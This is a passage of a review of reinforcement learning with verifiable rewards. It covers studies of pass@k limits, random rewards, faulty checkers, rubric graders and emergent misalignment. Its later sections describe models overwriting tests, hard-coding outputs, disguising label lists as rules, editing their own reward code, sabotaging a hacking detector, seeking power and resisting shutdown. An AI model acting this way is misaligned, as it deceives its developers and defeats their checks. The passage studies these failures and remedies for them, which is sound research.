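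Yue and colleagues followed one Qwen2.5-7B model through 450 training steps. The table gives its scores on the 2,000 Omni-MATH problems used for training and on 821 others.

| Training step | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
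| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The larger fall after longer training in the last column may come from the small training set rather than from the length of training. With 128 problems per step, the model went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. From step 150 to step 450, its accuracy rose by 16.4 points on those problems and by 3.2 points on new ones, so it was probably memorising the training problems by then. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps but went through its questions only 1.6 times.

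In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, for many more steps than was usual at the time. They report that it beat its starting model at every k, including on some tasks where the starting model failed however many attempts they allowed. They argue that earlier studies missed this because they stopped training too soon and used too few kinds of task.

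Their result is the strongest reply, and it raises the question of where a solution comes from if the starting model never produces it. A reward can't reinforce a response that never occurs, as the theory of GRPO shows. Part of the answer is that an experiment can only show that the model found no solution in the attempts sampled. If 128 attempts contain no success, the true success rate may still be as high as about 2%, and training samples far more than 128 responses. The model can also learn something on easier problems that helps it solve harder ones.

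Researchers can encourage that kind of transfer with a curriculum, which orders the problems by difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. A problem that the model solves once in a million tries gives almost no signal. If practice on easier problems raises the rate to one in a hundred, about 15% of groups of 16 responses contain a success, and ordinary reinforcement learning can raise the rate further. Comparing the trained model with the original base model at any practical k would then show a new ability, even though every update only reinforced a response that the current model had already produced.

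Yue and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They leave open whether larger-scale training can surpass the base model, and they suggest better exploration and tasks in which the model gets feedback over several turns. They also point out that text is harder than a board game. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from nothing, but a language model that strays far from its pretrained behavior mostly writes nonsense and earns no reward, so pretraining makes learning possible but also keeps the model close to that behavior.

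*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on the sceptical side, used an access policy, a program that allows or blocks requests from an AI agent. The model saw an allowed or blocked request and had to name a set of facts that was enough to force the decision, with no fact that could be dropped. It could test altered requests or ask whether a set of facts was sufficient, up to 30 times. A computer can try every possible request to this policy, so the researchers knew every correct answer, and a faulty checker could not explain poor results.

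One experiment began with a 4-billion-parameter model that had been trained to imitate 148 solutions by larger models and was exactly right on 53% of 64 new cases. Reinforcement learning raised this by 3 points, or about two cases, which could easily be due to chance. After this training, the model stopped testing altered requests and used its whole allowance to ask about candidate sets. On the same task, a model trained to imitate 2,000 runs of a simple algorithm, which removes facts one at a time and keeps those that matter, was exactly right 92% of the time.

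The experiment is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can add, because Arunkumar and colleagues ran only 25 steps, and a second attempt from a different starting point diverged. It does show that an exact checker isn't enough by itself. The model that succeeded through imitation had learned a routine for the policy it trained on. On three policies it had never seen, its answers were sufficient in 94% of cases but exactly right in only 48%.

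### Random rewards and remembered problems

Some of the accuracy gain may not depend on the reward being correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with useless or misleading rewards as well as correct ones. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, rewarding responses at random raised it by 21.4, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1. The useless or misleading rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

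The researchers attribute this to what the Qwen model learned in pretraining. The model often reasons by writing code that it doesn't run, and these responses are correct more often than its others. Training made the model do this more often, even when the reward carried no information about correctness. A developer who saw only the rise in accuracy might conclude that the checker had taught the model mathematics.

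The way a base model is tested can also inflate the measured gain. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no sample solutions in the prompt, to match how they tested the trained models, and note that base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical text in this setting. Their GRPO training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 34.5% to 74.4% on MATH-500 within 150 steps. Much of that gain may come from the model learning to finish a solution and put the answer in the format the checker accepts. That skill is useful, but a few dozen demonstrations might have taught it too.

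Test problems in the pretraining data are another possible source of gains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave a Qwen2.5 mathematics model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in more than half of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 4%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards consistently improved the model's results. When a model has memorized a test, random rewards may therefore mostly help it recall the answers.

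To reduce contamination, DeepSeek removed any pretraining text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question or reference solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. It also took its mathematical training problems from competitions held before 2023. It acknowledges that the filter misses paraphrases and that tests published before 2024 may be contaminated.

A test that did not exist during training avoids the problem. The next table compares the 2024 AIME with the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release.

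| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 75% |
| OpenAI o1 | 79.2% | 80% |

DeepSeek-V3 scored 17 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, although GPT-4o and o1 did no worse on them. With so few problems, the drop may be chance, or some of the 2024 questions may have been in V3's training data. R1, which shares V3's pretraining, lost only 5 points, less than one problem on a 15-question paper. Its lead over V3 was 41 points on the old test and 53 on the new one, so remembered problems can't explain it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verifiable rewards, because R1 was also trained with its own demonstrations and preference rewards, though V3's training included some of each too.

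The large rise in accuracy therefore still holds for strong base models with long training. Gains shown only for one Qwen family on an old benchmark are less convincing, particularly if nobody ran the same training with a random reward.

### Unequal numbers of samples

Comparisons can also mislead when one method uses more computation. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the algorithm DAPO scored 31.4% on the Omni-MATH training problems after training, while the other five scored 24.4% to 28.6%. But DAPO needed three to six times as many samples per training batch, because it draws new samples to replace groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong. On new problems it scored 26.5%, and three algorithms that used fewer samples scored higher.

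Long responses cause a similar difficulty at test time. If a trained model writes ten times as much per response, one of its attempts uses as much computation as ten from the base model. In the example with 100 problems, a single attempt by the trained model succeeds 40% of the time, while ten attempts by the base model include a correct answer 65% of the time. But the extra attempts help a user only if they can identify the correct one, for example with unit tests. For most questions users have no answer key, so accuracy on a single attempt matters more.

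DeepSeek compared R1 with a majority vote over GPT-4o attempts that used a similar number of tokens. On problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens per problem. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o attempts barely improved its result, although together they used more tokens than one R1 attempt. On the 2024 AIME, a vote over 64 samples raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, so its most common answer was still wrong on most problems. A vote also raised R1's score, from 79.8% to 86.7%.

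DeepSeek attributes R1's advantage to its ability to correct a mistake within one response, whereas separate samples can't build on one another. However, GPT-4o is a different model with different pretraining. A vote over samples from DeepSeek-V3-Base, using as many tokens as R1-Zero, would have shown much more directly how much of the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% extra sampling could produce.

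## Experiments with faulty checkers and rubric graders

In the mathematics experiments, an answer key was enough to judge almost every answer. Checkers for programs, logic puzzles and open questions make more mistakes, and researchers have tested how those mistakes affect training. Some experiments found almost no harm, while others ended with a model that cheated on nearly every task.

### Errors at random

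In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems from MBPP. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests a response passes. For each group of 16 responses, the researchers ran the tests and then, with a set probability, reversed every result in the group. They scored the trained models on 90 other problems without reversing any results.

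The model scored 48.7% before training. Its best score during training averaged 90.0% with an accurate checker, 89.6% when the checker reversed 20% of groups, 88.0% at 30%, 81.7% at 40% and 59.9% at 50%. The 0.4-point loss at 20% is smaller than the uncertainty, as the researchers' interval for scores late in training includes a loss of nearly 3 points.

GRPO tolerates this noise because reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. When 20% of groups are reversed, the other 80% still push the model the right way, so the average push has 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of its full strength, and it falls to zero only when half the groups are reversed.

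But real checkers rarely misjudge 16 responses at once. At an error rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 89.1% when they reversed the results of whole groups, 86.4% when they reversed those of single responses, and 85.4% when they reversed single tests. Separate errors scramble the ranking within a group, so the tolerance for error rates up to 20% applies to a mild kind of noise.

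The researchers also set the rates of the two kinds of error separately. For each group, one random draw decided whether the checker turned every pass into a failure, and another decided whether it turned every failure into a pass. The table gives the best score at each pair of rates, almost always from a single run.

| Rate of rejecting right results | 5% of wrong results accepted | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
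|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.2 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| 15% | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 88.6 |
| 30% | 90.0 | 89.3 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 86.4 |
| 40% | 89.1 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| 50% | 89.6 | 86.0 | 88.8 | 84.3 | 78.1 |

The table can't show which kind of error is worse, as the researchers acknowledge. If only one of the two errors affects a group, all the responses get the same reward and GRPO learns nothing from them, whichever error it was. Swapping the two error rates therefore changes nothing, and cells that mirror each other across the diagonal, such as 86.0 and 88.6, should differ only by chance. The largest such difference is 2.6 points, more than most of the losses in the upper left of the table.

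When both error rates were 50%, the test results contained no information on average, yet the model still reached 78.1%. The researchers had left the penalty for responses without a code block intact, so learning to finish a response and format it may explain much of the rise from 48.7% in every run.

### Errors that repeat

A model can't learn to trigger a checker's random errors, because they don't depend on its response. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors that depend on the response's content. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and an OLMo 3 model with 7 billion on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the answers exactly, so they could plant a fault in the checker and still measure true accuracy.

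| Planted fault | True accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Rises more slowly to a similar final level |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | Rises more slowly to a similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

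When the checker rejected a formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and from then on received accurate rewards. When it accepted answers close to the right one, nearly every response passed by about step 50, so the models had little left to learn from.

The two accepted words had different effects because the models also changed the rest of their answers. A model rewarded for "Certainly" began with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637.

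The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome. A checker that accepted near misses unevenly around the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them evenly caused only a plateau, despite its higher error rate. Egashira and colleagues conclude that developers can't judge a checker by its average accuracy on a fixed set of responses. Their experiments used one kind of arithmetic and faults they designed to be easy to trigger.

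### A test suite with gaps

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the errors of a test suite in real use. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them every time. MBPP+, a related project, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion parameters) on the same 250 problems with the same amount of computation, one using the original tests and the other using the extra tests. Each version had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang wrote down the main predictions and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

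On 292 new problems scored with extra tests, the model trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the model trained on the original tests. The 90% interval runs from −0.42 to +0.74, well inside the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. The model trained on the original tests had earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but this advantage didn't carry over to new problems. For two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, the difference also stayed within the margin when Zhang pooled the new problems.

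About 15% of the programs that earned reward from the original tests failed the extra ones. Some of these programs were correct, because the extra tests have faults too, such as using inputs that the problem doesn't allow or expecting a different convention. Zhang went through all 2,821 cases for the Qwen model and classed 47.57% as truly wrong. The share was 45.37% for the DeepSeek model and 62.78% for the Meta model.

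The share is large in all three models, but its exact size is uncertain. One person made all of these rulings, and the Qwen figure was 68.84% before later versions of the rules excused more programs. The interval is also wide, from 36% to 61%, because the errors cluster on a few problems.

Although training rewarded wrong programs, their share of the rewarded programs stayed between 14.5% and 15.2% throughout the Qwen runs. This fits the simplest theoretical case, in which accepted errors grow only if they outnumber correct responses. Zhang also sampled the three models before reinforcement learning. On 9 of the 11 problems where accepted errors kept recurring, the same wrong output was already at least as common among the responses that the original tests accepted. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the model wasn't repeating a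 single program.

Some harm may be too small for the experiment to detect. Zhang notes that five runs can't reliably reveal a true gap between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. On the 47 new MBPP problems whose original tests had known gaps, training on extra tests made the Qwen model do 1.60 points better but the DeepSeek model 1.39 points worse. The models were small and the programs short. Runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Meta models showed no growth in accepted errors, though the test on the Meta model was too weak to rule out a rise of a few points.

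### Lists where the task asked for a rule

A checker can work as designed and still not test what the task asks for. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains labeled as going east or west and asked for a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker applies the rule to the listed trains and compares the results with the labels. A response that says "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" passes this check without stating any rule.

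To detect such responses, the researchers renamed every train and car and checked the same response again. The colours and other properties stayed the same, so a real rule still gives the right directions, but a list fails because the trains it names no longer exist. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed before the renaming and failed afterwards. This required only the final answers, so they could test models whose developers don't publish the weights or the reasoning.

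Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows the share each model solved with a real rule, averaged over the four levels, and the number of shortcuts.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 80% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 68% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 55% | 0 |
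| GPT-5 nano | 47% | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 39% | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 45% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 41% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0 |

With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini found more real rules but also gave more shortcuts. The paper reports 84 shortcuts at high effort in its text and 83 in its table. All but one of the 83 came from the two harder levels. On the hardest level, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for 3% of the tasks and gave a shortcut on 184 of 250, so its accuracy under the usual checker would have been about 77%.

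Some shortcuts were plain lists. Others were lists written to look like rules, such as saying that a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or any of a series of other named cars. A person skimming the answers would probably catch the plain lists but might miss the disguised ones.

Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. OpenAI hasn't published its methods, so they presume that it trained the GPT-5 models this way. OLMo 3 32B, which certainly was trained this way, took no shortcuts, while OLMo 3.1 32B, which had more of this training, took 13.

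Their training experiment is better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the usual checker and one with the renaming checker, and scored each copy with both checkers. In the run trained with the usual checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The score from the usual checker then kept rising while the score from the renaming checker levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, with a maximum reward of 10. In the run trained with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the fault in the checker was the only planned difference between the runs.

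### Files the model could edit

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task with a deliberate loophole. The model gets a few numbers and a target and has to write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. For 3, 5, 7 and a target of 26, a correct answer is 3 × 7 + 5. The problem and the test are in separate files, and the model can edit both. It can change the target to 15 and answer 3 + 5 + 7, or rewrite the test so that any answer passes. Either trick earns the full reward, but a hidden check against the original problem detects it.

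The researchers used reinforcement learning to train eight models that already followed instructions on this task. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then studied the usual training order, in which imitation comes before reinforcement learning. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats that o4-mini had produced unprompted. The filter couldn't remove them because it relied on the same faulty test.

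After training on these demonstrations, most of the models that had been honest began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96% of problems when it always chose its most probable response, and on 85% when it sampled normally. The models also became worse at solving the problems honestly. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, however, and two smaller models cheated on less than 20% of problems.

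The demonstrations also determined how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always overwrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, never overwrote the test and changed the target instead.

In a further experiment, the researchers held the number of demonstrations at 2,000 and varied the share of cheats between 5% and 20%. Three small models cheated earlier when the share was 10% or 20%. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% cheating, compared with roughly 60% without demonstrations. The honest examples may have taught it enough arithmetic to make cheating less useful.

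The behavior also spread to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues tested three models on HumanEval, a set of Python tasks, and showed them some of the tests. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed those tests, the share that only hard-coded the expected outputs or used a similar trick rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. A small language model classified the solutions, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial.

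The researchers then tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, the model that cheated most.

| Remedy | Cheating | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to change the test | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
| Milder instruction | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Telling the model to cheat in training, then removing the instruction | Below 20% | Falls early, then partly recovers |
| Lower reward for detected cheating | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps rising |
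| Removing cheats from the demonstrations | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |

Removing the cheats requires a correct check of each demonstration only once, while lowering the reward requires a detector that runs throughout training. Detection was easy here because every cheat altered either the test or the given numbers and target, so a program could find it by comparing the files with the originals. That comparison would not detect a shortcut like the lists of trains, which makes no such changes.

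Demonstrations can also reduce cheating if they supply part of the reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a method that learns a second reward from demonstrations and adds it to the checker's. On Countdown-Code, the method came close to the accuracy of training on the hidden check, with very little cheating, although 10% of the demonstrations were cheats. The second reward may discourage cheating because a policy that cheats on most problems no longer resembles demonstrations that are 90% honest. According to the paper, this depends on the demonstrations containing the desired behaviour.

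### Why the results differ

The persistence of a checker's errors can't fully explain the harm they do. Random errors cancel over many updates, while an error that always accepts the same kind of response rewards it every time. But the gaps in MBPP's tests were as persistent as the planted faults and did little measurable harm.

The experiments also differ in whether one trick works on every problem. Each gap in MBPP's tests lets through some wrong programs for one problem, so exploiting it probably teaches the model little about the next. Listing labels, writing "python" or overwriting the test works on every problem, so each reward strengthens the same behaviour. None of the experiments isolates this factor, but it fits all of their results.

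A model must also try a trick before a reward can reinforce it. Most models in Countdown-Code didn't cheat until they had seen a few demonstrations. In the MBPP experiment, the models already wrote the wrong programs as ordinary mistakes, so training could reinforce them without the models having to discover anything new. Harder tasks also favor tricks, because honest attempts usually fail and so earn little reward.

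Short experiments can miss the problem. If the researchers had stopped the OLMo run with the trains at step 200, they would have seen no gap between the two scores. Zhang's runs lasted longer than 200 steps but used easier tasks, and a gap may take longer to appear when there is no general trick for the model to find.

Model size has no consistent effect across these studies. In Countdown-Code, the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters mostly cheated more than the smaller ones. On the train puzzles, GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than its smaller versions, perhaps because it found more real rules. The reassuring result for models of about 1 billion parameters doesn't show what much larger models would do on the same tests.

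### Testing the checker before training

Developers can look for gaps in a checker before using it to train a model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapted fuzzing, which tests software by feeding a program many odd inputs to provoke mistakes. Ray wrote simple checkers with common faults and generated wrong responses to exploit them. The mathematics checker accepted a response if the first number in it was right. The second checker was for tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to run outside software, and it checked only that the required fields were present. The third ran a few visible tests on a program and also accepted the program if it printed the expected answer.

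Ray then added stricter checks one at a time. The table gives the share of wrong responses that each checker still accepted.

| Checker | At first | After each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83% | 23% (marked final answer), 23% (no contradictory answers), 0% (tight numerical match) |
| Tool calls | 87% | 75% (right tool), 37% (right values), 25% (no extra fields), 12% (no duplicate fields), 0% (exact format) |
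| Programs | 55% | 26% (exact return value), 0% (hidden tests) |

The zeros apply only to the responses that Ray generated, and Ray designed the checks with the same faults in mind. The table is more useful for showing which checks matter most. Ray used simple search and learning procedures that choose among prepared responses, and didn't train a language model. With the faulty mathematics checker, the search procedure reached an average reward of 0.97, but only 15% of its responses were correct.

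Ray also tested math-verify, an open-source checker. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right number in the text without giving it as a marked final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses in the test, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third program, for tool calls, accepted no wrong responses, but only because it couldn't read any of the 80 it received.

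Stricter checkers may reject correct answers in unusual formats, but the experiments with planted faults suggest that this harms training less than accepting wrong answers does. A model can learn to write in the accepted format unless the checker rejects every format the model is able to produce.

A test suite can also be audited by comparing it with a larger one. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from each model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted where accepted errors would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for the Qwen model. On problems flagged in the audit, 46% of rewarded programs were accepted errors, compared with 2% on problems with no flags. Repairing the tests of 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the accepted errors. The stronger tests barely improved the trained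 model, so their main benefit at this scale is an accurate record of training progress.

Where no larger test suite exists, a strong language model might check accepted programs by reading them. In a separate exploratory study, Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read individual programs that had passed the original tests and score them without running them. Among programs by the two smaller replication models, a randomly chosen correct program got a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. For programs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written itself, the figure was 62%, where chance would give 50%. Another developer's model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, was not detectably better at judging DeepSeek's programs, so the lower figure may be due to errors that are harder to spot rather than a bias towards the model's own work. Such an auditor may therefore help least with the strongest models.

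### Rubrics for tasks without one right answer

Unit tests can't check an explanation of opportunity cost, but a rubric can divide the judgement into separate criteria. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for defining opportunity cost as the value of the best alternative given up, 3 points for an example and 2 for noting that the cost needn't be money. A grader, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the number of points earned divided by the total, so a response with only the definition and the example earns 0.8. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a reward of this form, and GRPO can train on it as it does on the share of unit tests passed.

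This reward can go wrong because the grader misjudges a criterion or because the rubric leaves something out. Plesner and colleagues isolated the first problem by replacing the unit tests for MBPP with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test, much as a grader goes through criteria. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score on the real tests was 87.1%, close to the 90.0% reached when the real tests gave the reward. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 70.4%, and it then fell to 65.2% while the judge's scores kept rising. Each result comes from a single run.

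Open questions have no real tests to compare with, so researchers use a second, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* describes grading the same responses with both judges every 20 training steps, on prompts unlike those used in training. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't produce this pattern, since it would shift a whole curve up or down by the same amount. That is right for a fixed bias, but a judge that marks down long answers becomes harsher as the policy's answers grow longer, which could also make the curves diverge.

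A stronger grader doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared trained models with their starting models. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while equally strong judges without it rated the trained model's overall quality lower. On medical questions, a stronger grader applied the rubric more accurately during training, but overall quality still fell by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.26 points with a weaker grader.

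*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which graders with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Criteria that reward including particular content, such as the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of these criteria to meeting 42.5%, but it did worse on criteria that require leaving something out. Its answers became longer and made more claims, and they were less concise and less accurate.

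In the example above, a response that already has the definition and the example gains 2 points by mentioning that the cost needn't be money. It loses no points for also adding a false statement about interest rates and three paragraphs of padding. Safety criteria have the same weakness. If a rubric rewards advice to consult a doctor, the model can add that advice to every answer without considering whether the patient needs a doctor.

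The judges without a rubric are also language models, and they have biases. A bias toward short answers would exaggerate the decline. But the reported losses include factual correctness as well as concision, so this bias probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

Researchers have proposed changing the rubric as well as the grader. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes rubric dropout, which leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every training step so that the rubric varies during training. This should make it harder for the policy to exploit a grader's mistake on any one criterion. Dropout can't add a missing criterion, though. If 90% of the rubric's weight rewards the presence of content, most random subsets will reward it too, and the model can still earn a higher reward by adding claims.

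*RubricArmor* instead repairs the rubric before training and presents this as a complement to dropout. In the opportunity cost example, a repair might add criteria that deduct points for false statements and for irrelevant material. Recognising a false statement is harder than finding a definition, so a more complete rubric also needs a stronger grader.

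## Experiments on what rewarded cheating teaches a model

In Countdown-Code, models that had learned to overwrite the test in an arithmetic puzzle also hard-coded answers to ordinary programming problems. This isn't surprising, since both tricks beat a checker. It would be more serious if a model rewarded for cheating also started to lie, or to act against its users, in tasks that don't involve a checker, and this might happen.

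Researchers first saw this kind of spread in experiments without reward hacking. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how, in 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write code with security holes. The model then gave dangerous advice to bored users and suggested crime as a way to make money. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to broad bad behaviour.

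### Copying someone else's cheats

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, tested whether harmless cheating has the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two Qwen3 models on over a thousand demonstrations of reward hacking in short tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then exploited the grading of new kinds of task, and when they could choose who graded them, they preferred less knowledgeable graders. In conversations unrelated to grading, GPT-4.1 also expressed a wish for power, encouraged users to harm others and tried to avoid being shut down.

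These models copied cheats that the researchers had selected, and no checker rewarded them for it. The experiment is therefore relevant to developers whose demonstrations contain cheats, as o4-mini's did in Countdown-Code. But only a small share of o4-mini's demonstrations were cheats, whereas the training set here contained nothing else.

The effect also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. After supervised fine-tuning, cheating spread to other coding problems much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models than in Qwen3 models. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen models were very slow to learn to cheat unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

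### Rewarding the model's own cheats

In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used rewards to train a model on a sequence of tasks with increasingly blatant ways to cheat, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering the checklist that graded the model's work. In the final task, which they kept out of training, the model could edit the code that computed its own reward. The trained model did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730, while a model without this training never did so in more than 100,000. Retraining the model not to cheat on the early tasks made reward editing rarer but didn't eliminate it.

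The researchers designed the sequence so that each step prepared the model for the next, and they gave the model access to the reward code. The final task also involved cheating a grader, so the experiment provides little evidence about behaviour where nothing is graded.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to make a coding test report success regardless of what the program does. They described these exploits either in the prompt or in invented documents that they trained the model on. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models.

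The model learned to cheat, and its scores on tests of unrelated bad behaviour rose at about the same point in training. When the researchers asked it a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses. It also tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking in 12% of its attempts at a programming task on the code for this research. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that later training on human feedback made the model behave well in chat but not in programming tasks.

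Here the model was rewarded for cheats it had written itself, but it had learned about the exploits from the researchers. A model that has to discover an exploit may learn something different from one that has read about it.

### A repetition with open models

Outside researchers couldn't check the result directly because Anthropic publishes neither the model's weights nor its training tasks. In March 2026, a separate team repeated the design with two OLMo 3 models, two GPT-OSS models and public programming problems. The team used three exploits and described them in the same two ways. All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the exploits but prohibited their use. When the descriptions came from about 70,000 invented documents instead of the prompt, both OLMo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did.

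Bad behaviour spread much less consistently than in Anthropic's experiment. The team used six tests, including one where the model can frame a colleague and another where it can disrupt a monitoring system. The table shows the share of bad responses for the four OLMo runs that learned from documents. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Run | Incriminates a colleague | Average of all six tests | Average of the other five |
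|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, first run | 65% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B, second run | 39% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| OLMo 3 32B, first run | 25% | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B, second run | 15% | 5.7% | 3.8% |

Most of the effect comes from one test. The increase was statistically significant for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with a copy trained the same way with the exploits disabled. It was less clear for the smaller model, because its comparison copy had also become slightly worse.

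The documents alone raised the average for OLMo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such rise. Some of the bad behaviour after training may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it. To separate the two effects, researchers need to test the model before and after reinforcement learning, and also test a copy trained without working exploits.

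The team also changed the grading. The original graders had marked small models' answers as misaligned when they were gibberish or misread the question, so the team replaced them with one grader that counted only clear bad intent. This makes the rates hard to compare with Anthropic's, but it can't explain why the rates varied so much between models. The team also fine-tuned OLMo 32B on insecure code, as Evans and colleagues had done with other models, and its average misalignment rate rose by only about 4 points. Open models of this size may be less prone to emergent misalignment whatever the training signal.

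### The kind of agent that cheats

The usual explanation is that the model learns what kind of agent it is. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text by many kinds of author, honest and dishonest. Fine-tuning on cheating makes a dishonest author's responses more probable, including those that show such authors' other habits.

A simplified model makes the idea precise. Suppose a model writes as an honest author 99% of the time and as a dishonest one 1% of the time. In a coding task, the honest author cheats in 1% of attempts and the dishonest author in 50%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a particular cheat came from the dishonest author is

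(0.01 × 0.50) / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

Training that reinforces the cheat therefore reinforces the dishonest author far out of proportion to its 1% share. The result changes if the prompt changes how often each author cheats. The rates in the table are invented for illustration.

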